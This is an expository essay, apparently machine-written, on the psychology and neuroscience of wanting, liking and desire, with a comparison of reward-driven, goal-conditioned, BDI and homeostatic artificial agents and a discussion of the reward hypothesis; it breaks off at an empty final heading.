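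The formula doesn't specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of sodium. If we inferred κ only from the rat's behaviour, we could fit any result, just as we could always say that the smoker acted on her strongest desire. But researchers can create a shortage of sodium independently of the rat's behaviour, and the formula then makes predictions that could turn out false: the rat's response to the salt cue should change at once, without further learning, and its responses to cues for other things should mostly stay the same. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents another model in which the body's sodium level makes salt attractive or aversive, so Zhang and colleagues' version is not the only way to describe these results.

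### Dopamine as a learning signal

Many neuroscientists think dopamine is mainly involved in learning. On this view, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the brain uses this difference to correct its expectations. The computational neuroscientists Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that "wanting" is the value a cue has acquired through this learning.

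The proposal can explain why dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue that predicts food than to the food itself. It also fits the behaviour that led Wise to his theory, in which animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually work less for food. If the drugs weaken the signal that normally maintains a cue's value, that value should fall a little each time the animal gets its food.

However, the rats had last learned a negative value for the salt lever, and they attacked it before any new taste could have corrected that value. Supporters of the learning view can add a separate planning system that predicts an action's result and how good it will be. Zhang and colleagues answer that such systems usually rely on past experience of how good the result is, and these rats had never tasted salt while they needed it.

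Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment that uses two sounds to separate learned prediction from "wanting". Rats heard an early sound, then a late sound just before they got sugar. The early sound already predicted the late one, so only the early sound carried new information, and a learning signal should be strongest there. But the rats approached the sugar dish much more when they heard the late sound, which was closer to the sugar. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the formula gives the early sound a pull of 0.9, because κ has no immediate reward to multiply. The late sound has a pull of 1 × κ, so if a drug raises κ from 1 to 3, the late sound's pull triples and the early sound's stays at 0.9.

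The researchers gave some rats amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, and had given other rats repeated doses a month earlier. Both treatments mainly increased the response of ventral pallidum neurons to the late sound. If dopamine affected the value of cues only through learning, the neurons' response to the sounds should have changed only after further training.

These results suggest that dopamine affects motivation directly, but they don't show that it has no role in learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that animals do not need dopamine to learn what is pleasant, and their dopamine-depleted rats still learned to dislike a sweet taste. Other kinds of learning may still depend on dopamine. Most of the evidence for the direct effect comes from the laboratory that proposed it, and that evidence would be more convincing if supporters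 of the learning view had run the same tests.

### Why addicts want more than they enjoy

Terry Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to addiction in 1993, in what they call the incentive-sensitisation theory. The argument is short:

1. In some people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it.
2. This change lasts for months or years after the person stops.
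3. Dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking".
4. So these people come to "want" the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it as much as they used to.

The theory is about people who are vulnerable to this change. Only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and many people take drugs for ordinary reasons such as fun or company.

One rival theory is that addicts take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. This fits the balance account, and the smoker's lozenge was meant to test it. Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that it is often true. But people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal symptoms can be modest and fairly brief. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, when they know they can't have one, but start to as it nears its end. If craving were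 just the discomfort of going without nicotine, it should build up throughout the flight.

In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more as time went on, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Some critics think Robinson and Berridge's theory requires liking to fall. Robinson and Berridge reply that it requires only a growing gap between wanting and liking, though they admit that a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. The drinkers still liked what they wanted, but their liking didn't increase, so it can't explain why they wanted alcohol more.

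The closest human parallel to switching the laser on and off is the treatment of Parkinson's disease with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take these drugs develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex. The urges typically decline when patients reduce or stop the medication. Other patients crave a different Parkinson's drug, L-dopa, and take far more than their doctors prescribed, although they don't necessarily like it more than patients without the craving do.

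Even so, Robinson and Berridge claim only that wanting something one doesn't like at all "may be possible" in a few extreme human cases. Their evidence is mostly about how much people enjoy a drug, whereas the balance account is about how much they expect to enjoy it. Zhang and colleagues argue that "wanting" can raise a drug's decision utility without changing its predicted utility, but to show this in addicts, researchers would have to ask them, just before they took the drug, how they expected to feel.

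### Is "wanting" a desire?

By "desire", philosophers usually mean a state that is directed at something and combines with beliefs to produce action. Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from more thoughtful desires, in which a person has a goal in mind and judges it worth pursuing. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a passage on the theory explaining that "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal.

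In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge discuss, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. It is very unlikely that they were acting on a conscious expectation of pleasure. Whether they desired cocaine depends on what counts as a desire. They did if a desire is any state that reliably steers someone towards a thing, but not if, as Moore assumed, people must have in mind the thing they desire.

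The rats behind the barrier give a better reason to call "wanting" a desire. They couldn't see the rod from where they started, and the laser stayed off until they got close to it, so neither the sight of the rod nor the stimulation made them cross the barrier. They seem to have remembered the rod and found a new way to reach it, which animals don't normally do by reflex.

A hedonist might still treat "wanting" as something that interferes with desire. The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins has compared the urges of addicts to the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which he thinks are probably not motivated at all. But an addict may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price, perhaps differently each time. He wants the money as a means, so that desire has to serve another one. If he expects neither pleasure nor relief from the drug, the obvious candidate is a desire for the drug itself.

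He may also sincerely want to give it up. Robinson and Berridge compare "wanting" to a starving person's hunger, which he can resist many times before he gives in. They don't think it overpowers an addicted person as a strong wind would, which was Aristotle's example of compulsion. The comparison with hunger resembles Steiner's account of the climber, who sets out if her desire is stronger than the effect of the hardship. However, Steiner assumed that she could ask herself how strong her desire would be, and an urge that grows suddenly at the sight of a drug may surprise even someone who has been recovering from addiction for years.

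## Does pleasure teach us what to want?

An addict's urge may have begun with pleasure, even if he now gets little from the drug. Pleasure could likewise explain why people have their desires without being what those desires are for. Garson calls this view reinforcement hedonism. He holds that people can have ultimate desires for many things, such as a friend's recovery or world peace, but that each desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Without that association, he argues, the desire would soon disappear, whatever the person believed about it. Some AI researchers similarly claim that reward shapes what a trained network pursues without being its goal.

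Garson compares the process to natural selection. A person has a pool of ultimate desires, some perhaps innate and others acquired. Those associated with pleasure persist, and the rest die out. Suppose someone starts helping at a homeless shelter because she wants the people there to be better off. If her evenings there usually feel good, she will go on wanting to help, and if they always make her miserable, she will probably stop. She doesn't have to notice the pattern, and she never helps *in order to* feel good.

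### What is left of Bentham

Most of the classic objections to hedonism concern what people aim at, so they don't affect this view. Butler's hungry man can want food rather than pleasure, and the person who refuses Nozick's experience machine can want real friends rather than the experience of having them. Garson counts a desire as associated with pleasure if the person enjoys *imagining* its satisfaction, so the view can also explain the woman who saves for her grandchildren, even though she will be dead before her desire is satisfied. The same applies to a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it, and to someone who enjoys imagining revenge but knows that the revenge itself would probably not be enjoyable.

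Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument doesn't easily apply to reinforcement hedonism either. They compared parents with the same mental machinery and different desires, whereas reinforcement hedonism is a claim about the machinery itself. The alternative is a mechanism that maintains desires without pleasure, and nobody knows what resources such a mechanism would need or how reliable it would be.

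Garson thinks Bentham was right that pain and pleasure govern us, and Butler was right that we want particular things. But Bentham's idea that we choose by calculating pleasure and pain does not hold, because a desire strengthened by past pleasure may not match the pleasure a person now expects.

The weakest part of the view is its claim that only pleasure maintains desires. Garson admits that he has no argument against a second mechanism that maintains them without pleasure. Allowing for imagined pleasure also makes the view harder to test. A widow may spend thirty years wanting her husband back, although nothing can satisfy the desire and thinking about it hurts. A reinforcement hedonist has to say that she also takes some pleasure in picturing his return. Perhaps she does, but we would need evidence other than her continuing desire.

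### Wanting watermelon

Garson's main empirical support comes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Dickinson and Balleine, in *Hedonics*, trace the idea to a holiday in Palermo, where Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and walked back to the market for more melon, but found the taste disgusting. A single bout of sickness can put people and rats off a new flavour they tasted an hour or more earlier, even if something else made them ill. Dickinson had therefore acquired the aversion before he set out, but he still wanted melon until he tasted it again.

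Dickinson and Balleine repeated this experience with rats. In a single session, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them. Immediately afterwards, the researchers upset the rats' stomachs by injecting them with a mild toxin. They later let the rats press the lever again but gave them no sugar water, so the rats could rely only on their memory of it. The rats pressed as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group had the same training and injection, but drank some sugar water in a separate cage before the test. These rats showed little interest in the lever.

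Pressing the lever had never led to anything unpleasant, so to stop pressing, the second group had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced sugar water and that sugar water was now disgusting. Psychologists call this kind of test *outcome devaluation*, and they call behaviour that passes it *goal-directed*. Dickinson and Balleine call the step in which the animal learns what the outcome is now worth *incentive learning*.

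Hunger works in a similar way. Rats that have learned to press a lever for a new food while well fed do not press more when they become hungry, unless they have already eaten that food while hungry. They seem to have to learn that it tastes better when they are hungry.

Some experiments gave a different result. The psychologist Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After he paired one of the foods with illness just once, the rats less often performed the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it again.

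Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggested that the difference came from how close the action was to the food. In the earlier studies, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, but Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. They therefore trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made eight rats ill straight afterwards and another eight only after six hours, a delay that prevents an aversion to the sugar water from forming.

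In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, the researchers made all 16 rats ill at once and let half of them taste the sugar water again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second.

Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the food depend partly on nearby cues, whose attraction can change without any new tasting. This may also explain why salt-deprived rats attacked the salt lever at once, whereas rats in these experiments had to taste a food before they valued it differently. The salt lever was only a cue, and gnawing it did not produce salt.

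### Pressing out of habit

Some rats keep pressing a lever for food even after they have learned that the food is disgusting. They would refuse the food if offered it, but the sight of the lever or the box is enough to make them press. Psychologists call this a habit. The usual explanation, from Thorndike, is that rewards have strengthened a link between the situation and the response, and the animal presses without thinking about the outcome.

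The same animal can show both kinds of behaviour in one session. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats previously exposed to amphetamine kept pressing the lever at the usual rate after their food had become sickening, but went to the food tray less often.

Long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, but the amount of practice isn't the only factor. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats free to press a lever throughout a session can form a habit after about 360 rewards. When pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. About half of those tones ended without food. In a later experiment, two groups earned the same number of rewards, but rats that earned food in every tone formed a habit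 and rats that earned it in half of the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

Animals retain their knowledge of the goal even after an action becomes a habit. In overtrained rats, temporarily switching off part of the prefrontal cortex made lever pressing depend on the value of the food again. Bouton found that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can have the same effect.

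A rat acting from habit is a problem for both main accounts. It presses a lever for food that it would reject, so it is not pursuing anticipated pleasure, but it doesn't seem to be acting on a desire for the food either. Earlier pleasure may still have shaped its behaviour by strengthening the response. In a goal-directed rat, pleasure instead changes how much the animal values the food. Garson's theory needs this second effect because it is about desires, not responses.

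### Does the feeling do the teaching?

A rat might stop wanting sugar water after tasting it again because it feels sick or because it has learned something new about the taste. Dickinson and Balleine tried to separate these explanations by giving some rats ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, before they tasted the sugar water again. In the later test, these rats pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it without the drug. The taste was the same for both groups, so the difference probably came from their reaction to it.

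The effect also works in the other direction. Midazolam, a sedative, increases rats' "liking" reactions to food. Rats that had eaten a food under midazolam later pressed more for it than rats that had eaten it without the drug.

When the researchers gave ondansetron during the lever test instead, it made no difference. This counts against the idea that a rat avoids the lever because the thought of sugar water makes it feel sick at that moment. Once the rat has learned the new value, it seems able to act on it without any feeling. Dickinson says he still avoids watermelon, though he doesn't know whether he would still find it disgusting.

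These results fit Garson's view well, but he admits they are also consistent with ordinary motivational hedonism. Before the second tasting, a rat might press because it expects to enjoy the sugar water, and afterwards it might stop because it expects to feel ill. Garson prefers his own interpretation because he thinks there are independent reasons to reject the claim that people aim only at pleasure.

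The experiments also do not prove that a conscious feeling is necessary. Dickinson and Balleine believe it is, and that pleasure and disgust evolved to connect the body's reflexes with the mind's goals. But they concede that an unconscious mechanism could in principle do the same job, as a sensor converts the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer. They also accept that values can come from sources other than pleasure and pain, so they make a weaker claim than Garson does.

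Garson says reinforcement hedonism would be undermined if some brain process turned out to both produce pleasure and strengthen desire, while the pleasure itself strengthened nothing. Ondansetron's effect doesn't rule this out, since the drug may act on a process that causes both the nausea and the loss of desire. The dopamine system is the most obvious candidate for a process that could strengthen desires without help from pleasure.

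### The prediction error

The learning signal that many neuroscientists attribute to dopamine has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, the prediction error δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

As before, r is the reward and γ the discount factor, and V is the program's current estimate of value. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive. The program then multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(state).

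Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows at the next step, after which nothing happens. At first the light has a value of 0, so the error when the juice arrives is

1 + 0 − 0 = 1

With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's value rises to 0.5. The next time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many repetitions, the value is almost 1, and the juice produces almost no error.

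The light itself now comes as a good surprise. If nothing predicts when it will come on, the situation just before it has a value of about 0, and with γ at 0.9 the error when it appears is

0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

So the error moves from the juice to the light as the program learns.

Dopamine neurons behave similarly. Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early in training, dopamine activity rose when the monkeys received the juice. Once they had learned the task, it rose when the light blinked instead. Schultz's group has also found that these neurons fire less than usual when expected juice doesn't arrive, as the formula predicts, because δ is then −1.

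Even in the early trials, activity rose when the monkeys received the juice rather than when they drank it. Pober suggests this was because they had probably tasted juice before, so the sight of it already predicted the taste.

The match with the formula is impressive, but it doesn't rule out other roles for dopamine. On Berridge's rival interpretation, dopamine makes cues attractive directly. The recordings make it unlikely that the dopamine signal is pleasure itself, because a trained monkey presumably still enjoys its juice after the juice has stopped producing the signal.

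The formula also doesn't explain everything Dickinson's rats did. A program that stored only a value for pressing the lever would have to press it and get a bad result before that value fell. Rats that had tasted the sugar water elsewhere stopped pressing without first getting a bad result from the lever, so they must also have known that pressing it produced sugar water.

### Is a desire a state of the reward system?

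Some philosophers think this research tells us what a desire is. They are dissatisfied with the common view that to want something is just to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected to that view with the example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. Rather like an overtrained rat, the man has the disposition but doesn't seem to *want* the radios on.

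Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that pleasure is activity in the brain's reward system, where she thought dopamine played the central role, and that this same activity is what ultimately motivates us. Berridge's finding that dopamine-depleted rats "liked" sugar without seeking it is strong evidence against this.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder dropped the link with pleasure in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, having an ultimate desire for something consists of your brain treating it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers the kind of learning that the prediction error describes. In their example, Juan, a beginner, is dancing with a more experienced partner, who smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, Juan wanted the smile or something it meant to him, such as her approval.

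Arpaly and Schroeder identify a desire with the reward system being organised so that perceiving or thinking of the desired thing contributes to a reward signal. The desire is not the signal itself, because people still have desires when they are asleep, just as a lamp is still wired to light up when it is off.

Pober's objection begins with two cases. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one years later, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs and tries them only to please her host, but she loves them. If Homer's reward system predicted 8 and got 0, and Marge's predicted 0 and got 8, their prediction errors were −8 and +8. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory then implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way, though most of us would say the opposite.

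Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that people are often wrong about what they want. Marge may always have wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this could explain both cases and relies more on an argument about timing. A desire has to move someone to act before he gets what he wants. The brain's response to a reward comes too late, when he gets it, but its expectation of a reward comes early enough. Pober therefore proposes that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding.

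This expectation is not a belief. Marge believed that she would hate frog legs, whereas Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth. Pober's theory also doesn't imply that people aim at reward, let alone pleasure. The monkey that responds to the light wants juice, and according to the theory, this wanting consists in an expectation about juice.

Dickinson's rats were in the same position as Homer. After their illness, they pressed the lever for sugar water that would have disgusted them, because they had not yet tasted it again. Pober's theory implies that the rats wanted the sugar water, and their behaviour suggests that they did. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that the rats wanted something else, which they mistakenly believed the lever would bring.

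Arpaly and Schroeder object that an expectation can be true or false and a desire cannot. Pober answers that the difference lies in what we do with the two states. If I believe that tomorrow will be sunny and wake up to rain, I should give up the belief, but if I want it to be sunny, I should change the weather if I can. This answer creates a new difficulty, because the reward system revises its expectations when they turn out to be wrong, just as we revise beliefs, even if those expectations also move us to act.

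The salt-deprived rats are another problem for Pober's theory. He describes expected reward as depending on values learned from experience, and the rats had only ever found salt unpleasant. In his description, the state of the body matters only when the reward arrives. His theory therefore seems to imply that the rats did not want salt when they rushed at the lever. He could let bodily need change the expectation directly, as κ does in Zhang and colleagues' formula, but then a desire would no longer be simply a learned prediction.

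The dispute affects how much we should blame addicts. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that drugs make the brain expect too much reward, and that this influences an addict's behaviour separately from his desire for the drug. Since they think we should judge people by their desires, they blame him less. If desires are expectations of reward, as Pober thinks, this influence is part of the desire and the excuse fails, though there may be others. Both sides cite Berridge and Robinson for the claim that addicts' brains overestimate the reward, but the paper they cite denies that dopamine carries learned predictions of reward.

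## How do reward-driven and goal-driven artificial agents choose?

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and recordings how a brain chooses, but the designer of an artificial agent writes down its rule of choice. We can therefore compare designs by giving each the same task. Our task is a version of Steiner's mountain climb. A robot is at a camp, and its owner would like a photograph from a nearby viewpoint. The robot can stay where it is or cross the rough ground in between, which wears down its wheels.

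### Adding up the reward

A return maximiser takes the action with the highest expected return. Suppose the robot gets −1 for each of five steps across the rough ground, 10 when it arrives on the sixth step, and 0 for staying at the camp. The return from crossing is then

−1 − γ − γ² − γ³ − γ⁴ + 10γ⁵

With γ at 0.9, the rough steps subtract about 4.1 from the return and the arrival adds about 5.9. The return is +1.8, so the robot crosses. With γ at 0.7, the steps subtract 2.8 and the arrival adds only 1.7. The return is −1.1, so the robot stays at the camp. The ground and the view are the same in both cases, and the decision changes at a γ of about 0.81. Uncertainty can also change the decision. If fog gives the robot only a 60 per cent chance of earning the 10, the arrival adds 3.5 on average even with γ at 0.9, and the robot stays.

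Like the climber near the summit, the robot chooses based only on what is still to come. With γ at 0.7, it would finish the journey if someone carried it the first three steps.

An owner who wants the robot to cross from the camp when γ is 0.7 can raise the reward for arriving to 20. The formula is the same whether we compare that 20 to an expected pleasure or to the strength of a desire.

### Being given a target

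*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the word "goal" has two uses in reinforcement learning. In one, an agent's goal is always to maximise its return. In the other, a goal is something to accomplish, such as getting to the refrigerator.

Goal-conditioned agents use the second sense. Their policy takes two inputs, the current situation s and a target g, and a common rule is to take the action a with the highest

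Q(s, a, g) = the expected return if the only reward is 1 for reaching g

If the target is the viewpoint, crossing is worth γ⁵, which is 0.59 with γ at 0.9 and 0.17 with γ at 0.7. Staying is worth 0, so the robot crosses in both cases. The rough ground matters only if it slows the robot down. Suppose a smooth path also leads to the viewpoint and reaches it on the twelfth step. With γ at 0.9, the return maximiser takes the smooth path, which is worth 3.1, while the goal-conditioned robot takes the rough one because it is quicker.

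Designers usually train such an agent on many different targets. They can also use its failed attempts as training data. If a robot sets out for the viewpoint and ends up at a boulder, the designers can record the attempt with the boulder as its target, since the robot's route is an example of how to reach the boulder. After training, the owner can change what the robot does by changing g, without any new rewards.

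A goal alone doesn't rank the ways an agent can fail to reach it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, an agent that walks into the fire is rated the same as one that never leaves the start.

Training a policy this way still uses reward, and the finished policy may not predict anything. A planner comes closer to a goal-driven agent in the strict sense. It uses a model of the terrain to predict where each route would end, then takes one it predicts will end at the viewpoint.

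### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out, not just combinations of beliefs and desires. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps three things separate: beliefs about the world, desires that may conflict, and intentions, which are the desires or plans it has decided to act on.

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to specify when an agent may drop a goal. Their theory rests on the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is not yet true, has chosen that p become true later, and will not give up this choice before it believes either that p is true or that p can never be true. In symbols, this is roughly

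P-GOAL(p) = BEL(not p) and GOAL(p later) and [GOAL(p later) lasts until BEL(p) or BEL(never p)]

Once the robot has adopted the viewpoint as a persistent goal, difficult ground matters only if it leads the robot to believe it can't get there, for instance because the battery will run out. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed". They contrast it with an agent whose commitment depends on a reason. If the robot is going only because its owner wants a photograph, it may also stop when it learns that she no longer wants one.

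Steiner's climber gives up if he loses hope or if hardship wears down his desire. The fanatical robot gives up only for the first reason, but it is this persistent only after it has adopted the goal. When deciding whether to adopt it, the robot may add up costs and benefits exactly as the return maximiser does.

Cohen and Levesque's theory also allows an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. The robot expects to scratch its wheels, but if they are still smooth when it arrives, it won't try to scratch them. Munindar Singh later showed that the original logic had inconsistencies and permitted some absurd cases, and other researchers have tried to repair it.

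Engineers now apply these ideas to agents built on large language models. In a typical agent, the model receives a goal in words and proposes the next step, while ordinary software carries out the steps and records progress. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the software commit to a plan once the plan has passed certain checks, such as human approval, and reconsider it only in response to specific events, such as new evidence or too much risk. An agent gets little done if it reconsiders too often, but may carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense if it reconsiders too rarely. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that each intention have explicit conditions for keeping and ending it, so that it can remain inactive for a while without lapsing.

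A language model can also write "I will send the photograph tomorrow" when nothing in the system tracks the promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise what they cannot deliver. Whether such an agent has a persistent goal depends on what it does after making the promise.

We can apply the same test to agents trained by reward. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a measure called the intention quotient. An agent counts as committed to a goal if its quotient for that goal stays high from some point on and falls sharply only when the agent believes it has succeeded or can no longer succeed. By this standard, an agent that maximises return might have something like a persistent goal even though its designer never specified one.

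### Making up a deficit

In the designs so far, someone outside the agent chooses the reward or the target. In Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the reward comes from the state of the agent's own body. Each bodily quantity h, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level h*. The drive D is the distance from the ideal, added up over all the quantities:

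D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here n and m are constants that determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

A homeostatic robot has no reason to cross for a photograph, but it may cross if sunlight at the viewpoint can charge its battery. Suppose a full battery holds 10 units, crossing uses 2, and the sunlight fills the battery at the next step. With n at 4 and m at 2, the drive is the square of the missing charge. If the robot starts with 4 units, its drive goes from 36 to 64 and then to 0, so its rewards are −28 and +64. With γ at 0.8, the return is −28 + 51.2 = +23.2, and the robot crosses. If it starts with 9 units, its drive goes from 1 to 9 and then to 0, so the return is −8 + 7.2 = −0.8, and it stays.

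Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this kind of return also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal over time, as long as it discounts the future. The reason is that

return = D(now) − (1 − γ) × [D(next) + γD(after that) + …]

The robot can't change its present drive, so it gets the highest return by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the first and last drives, so a route that nearly destroyed the robot would give the same total as a safe one that ended in the same state.

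In this design, a reward can only be the removal of a lack. Schopenhauer thought the same of pleasure, although here the lack is only a difference between numbers. Hartmann objected that a good taste can please someone who lacks nothing. Keramati and Gutkin model something similar to explain overeating. They add a constant T to the reward for very tasty food, so a simulated animal goes on eating after it has reached its ideal state.

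In an older experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. They soon began using a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, although both would have relieved their thirst. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a drink will reduce the drive, and rewards the animal according to that estimate.

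The theory also covers actions taken before any deficit exists. In another experiment, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the formula for "wanting" can't explain this, because when the signal came, the animals had no deficit for it to amplify.

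*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that researchers have since combined this kind of reward with large neural networks and tested it on real robots. In simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to find food to stay near their ideal state. Another version gives each need its own small learner, and the learners compete to decide the next action. This seems to help agents in complex environments.

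The designs also respond differently to surprises. Suppose each robot has taken one step and finds that the penalty for each of the remaining four has tripled. For the return maximiser with γ at 0.9, continuing is now worth about −3.8. A different surprise would be the robot learning that its owner no longer needs the photograph.

| Design | The ground is rougher than expected | The owner no longer needs the photograph |
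|---|---|---|
| Return maximiser | Stops | Carries on if arriving still earns 10 |
| Goal-conditioned agent | Carries on | Carries on until someone changes the target |
| Agent with a persistent goal | Carries on unless it thinks it can't arrive | Stops only if its commitment depended on her wish |
| Homeostatic agent | Carries on if its battery is low enough | Carries on, for the sunlight |

### Can we write every goal as a reward?

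These differences might disappear if we chose the rewards differently. Keramati and Gutkin turned the goal of staying near an ideal state into a reward, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a more general method. More generally, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his reward hypothesis that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

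In one sense, any goal can trivially be expressed as a reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if a goal is just a fixed way of behaving, we can give the agent +1 whenever it behaves that way and −1 whenever it doesn't. This is like a hedonist calling whatever a person does "pleasant".

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the hypothesis more content. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They also require the reward to be Markov, which means that it depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

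1. *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two futures A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on that step.

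The first four are standard conditions for rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. If a goal meets only those four, we can still define the reward for each step as the value that step adds to everything that came before. But the agent may need to remember its entire past to calculate the reward.

The fifth condition excludes some very simple tasks. Suppose the robot passes two gates in turn, and its owner wants it to go left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right at the first gate, and c for left and d for right at the second. The two acceptable routes return a + γd and b + γc. The two unacceptable ones return a + γc and b + γd. Each pair adds up to a + b + γ(c + d), so the acceptable routes can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Letting the reward depend on what the robot did at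 the first gate solves the problem.

This is a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues. They also show that on a grid, no Markov reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" if the agent's situation includes only its position. To find out how common such cases are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. They give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

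Memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose the owner wants as many photographs as possible, with at most a 10 per cent chance of the robot tipping over. A careful plan brings 5 photographs with no risk, and a fast plan brings 9 with a 20 per cent risk, so she prefers the careful plan. If a coin flip determines whether the robot carries out the plan or stays at home, the careful plan brings 2.5 photographs on average with no risk, and the fast plan brings 4.5 with a 10 per cent risk. Both are now allowed, so she prefers the fast one, which violates independence.

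A fanatical version of the persistent goal violates continuity. Suppose the robot would rather arrive undamaged than with ruined wheels, but would accept ruined wheels to avoid the slightest chance of not arriving. Then no gamble between arriving undamaged and staying at home is exactly as good as arriving with ruined wheels. If its owner uses a finite reward instead, the robot will refuse to ruin its wheels when doing so would improve its chance of arriving by a small enough amount.

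*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One modal goal is to reach the viewpoint while always being able to get back. Each class contains goals that no Markov reward can express.

Completeness is perhaps the hardest condition to accept. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Bentham's method and reward functions both require such a scale. Abel and his colleagues recommend that researchers keep using rewards but also consider other ways to describe goals, such as logical formulas.

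For many everyday tasks, reward-driven and goal-driven agents therefore differ less than they seem to. If an owner's preferences meet the five conditions, a suitable reward can make a return maximiser rank the robot's options exactly as she does. But she still has to find that reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so she may also need to know which environment the robot will work in.

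### Paying for the means

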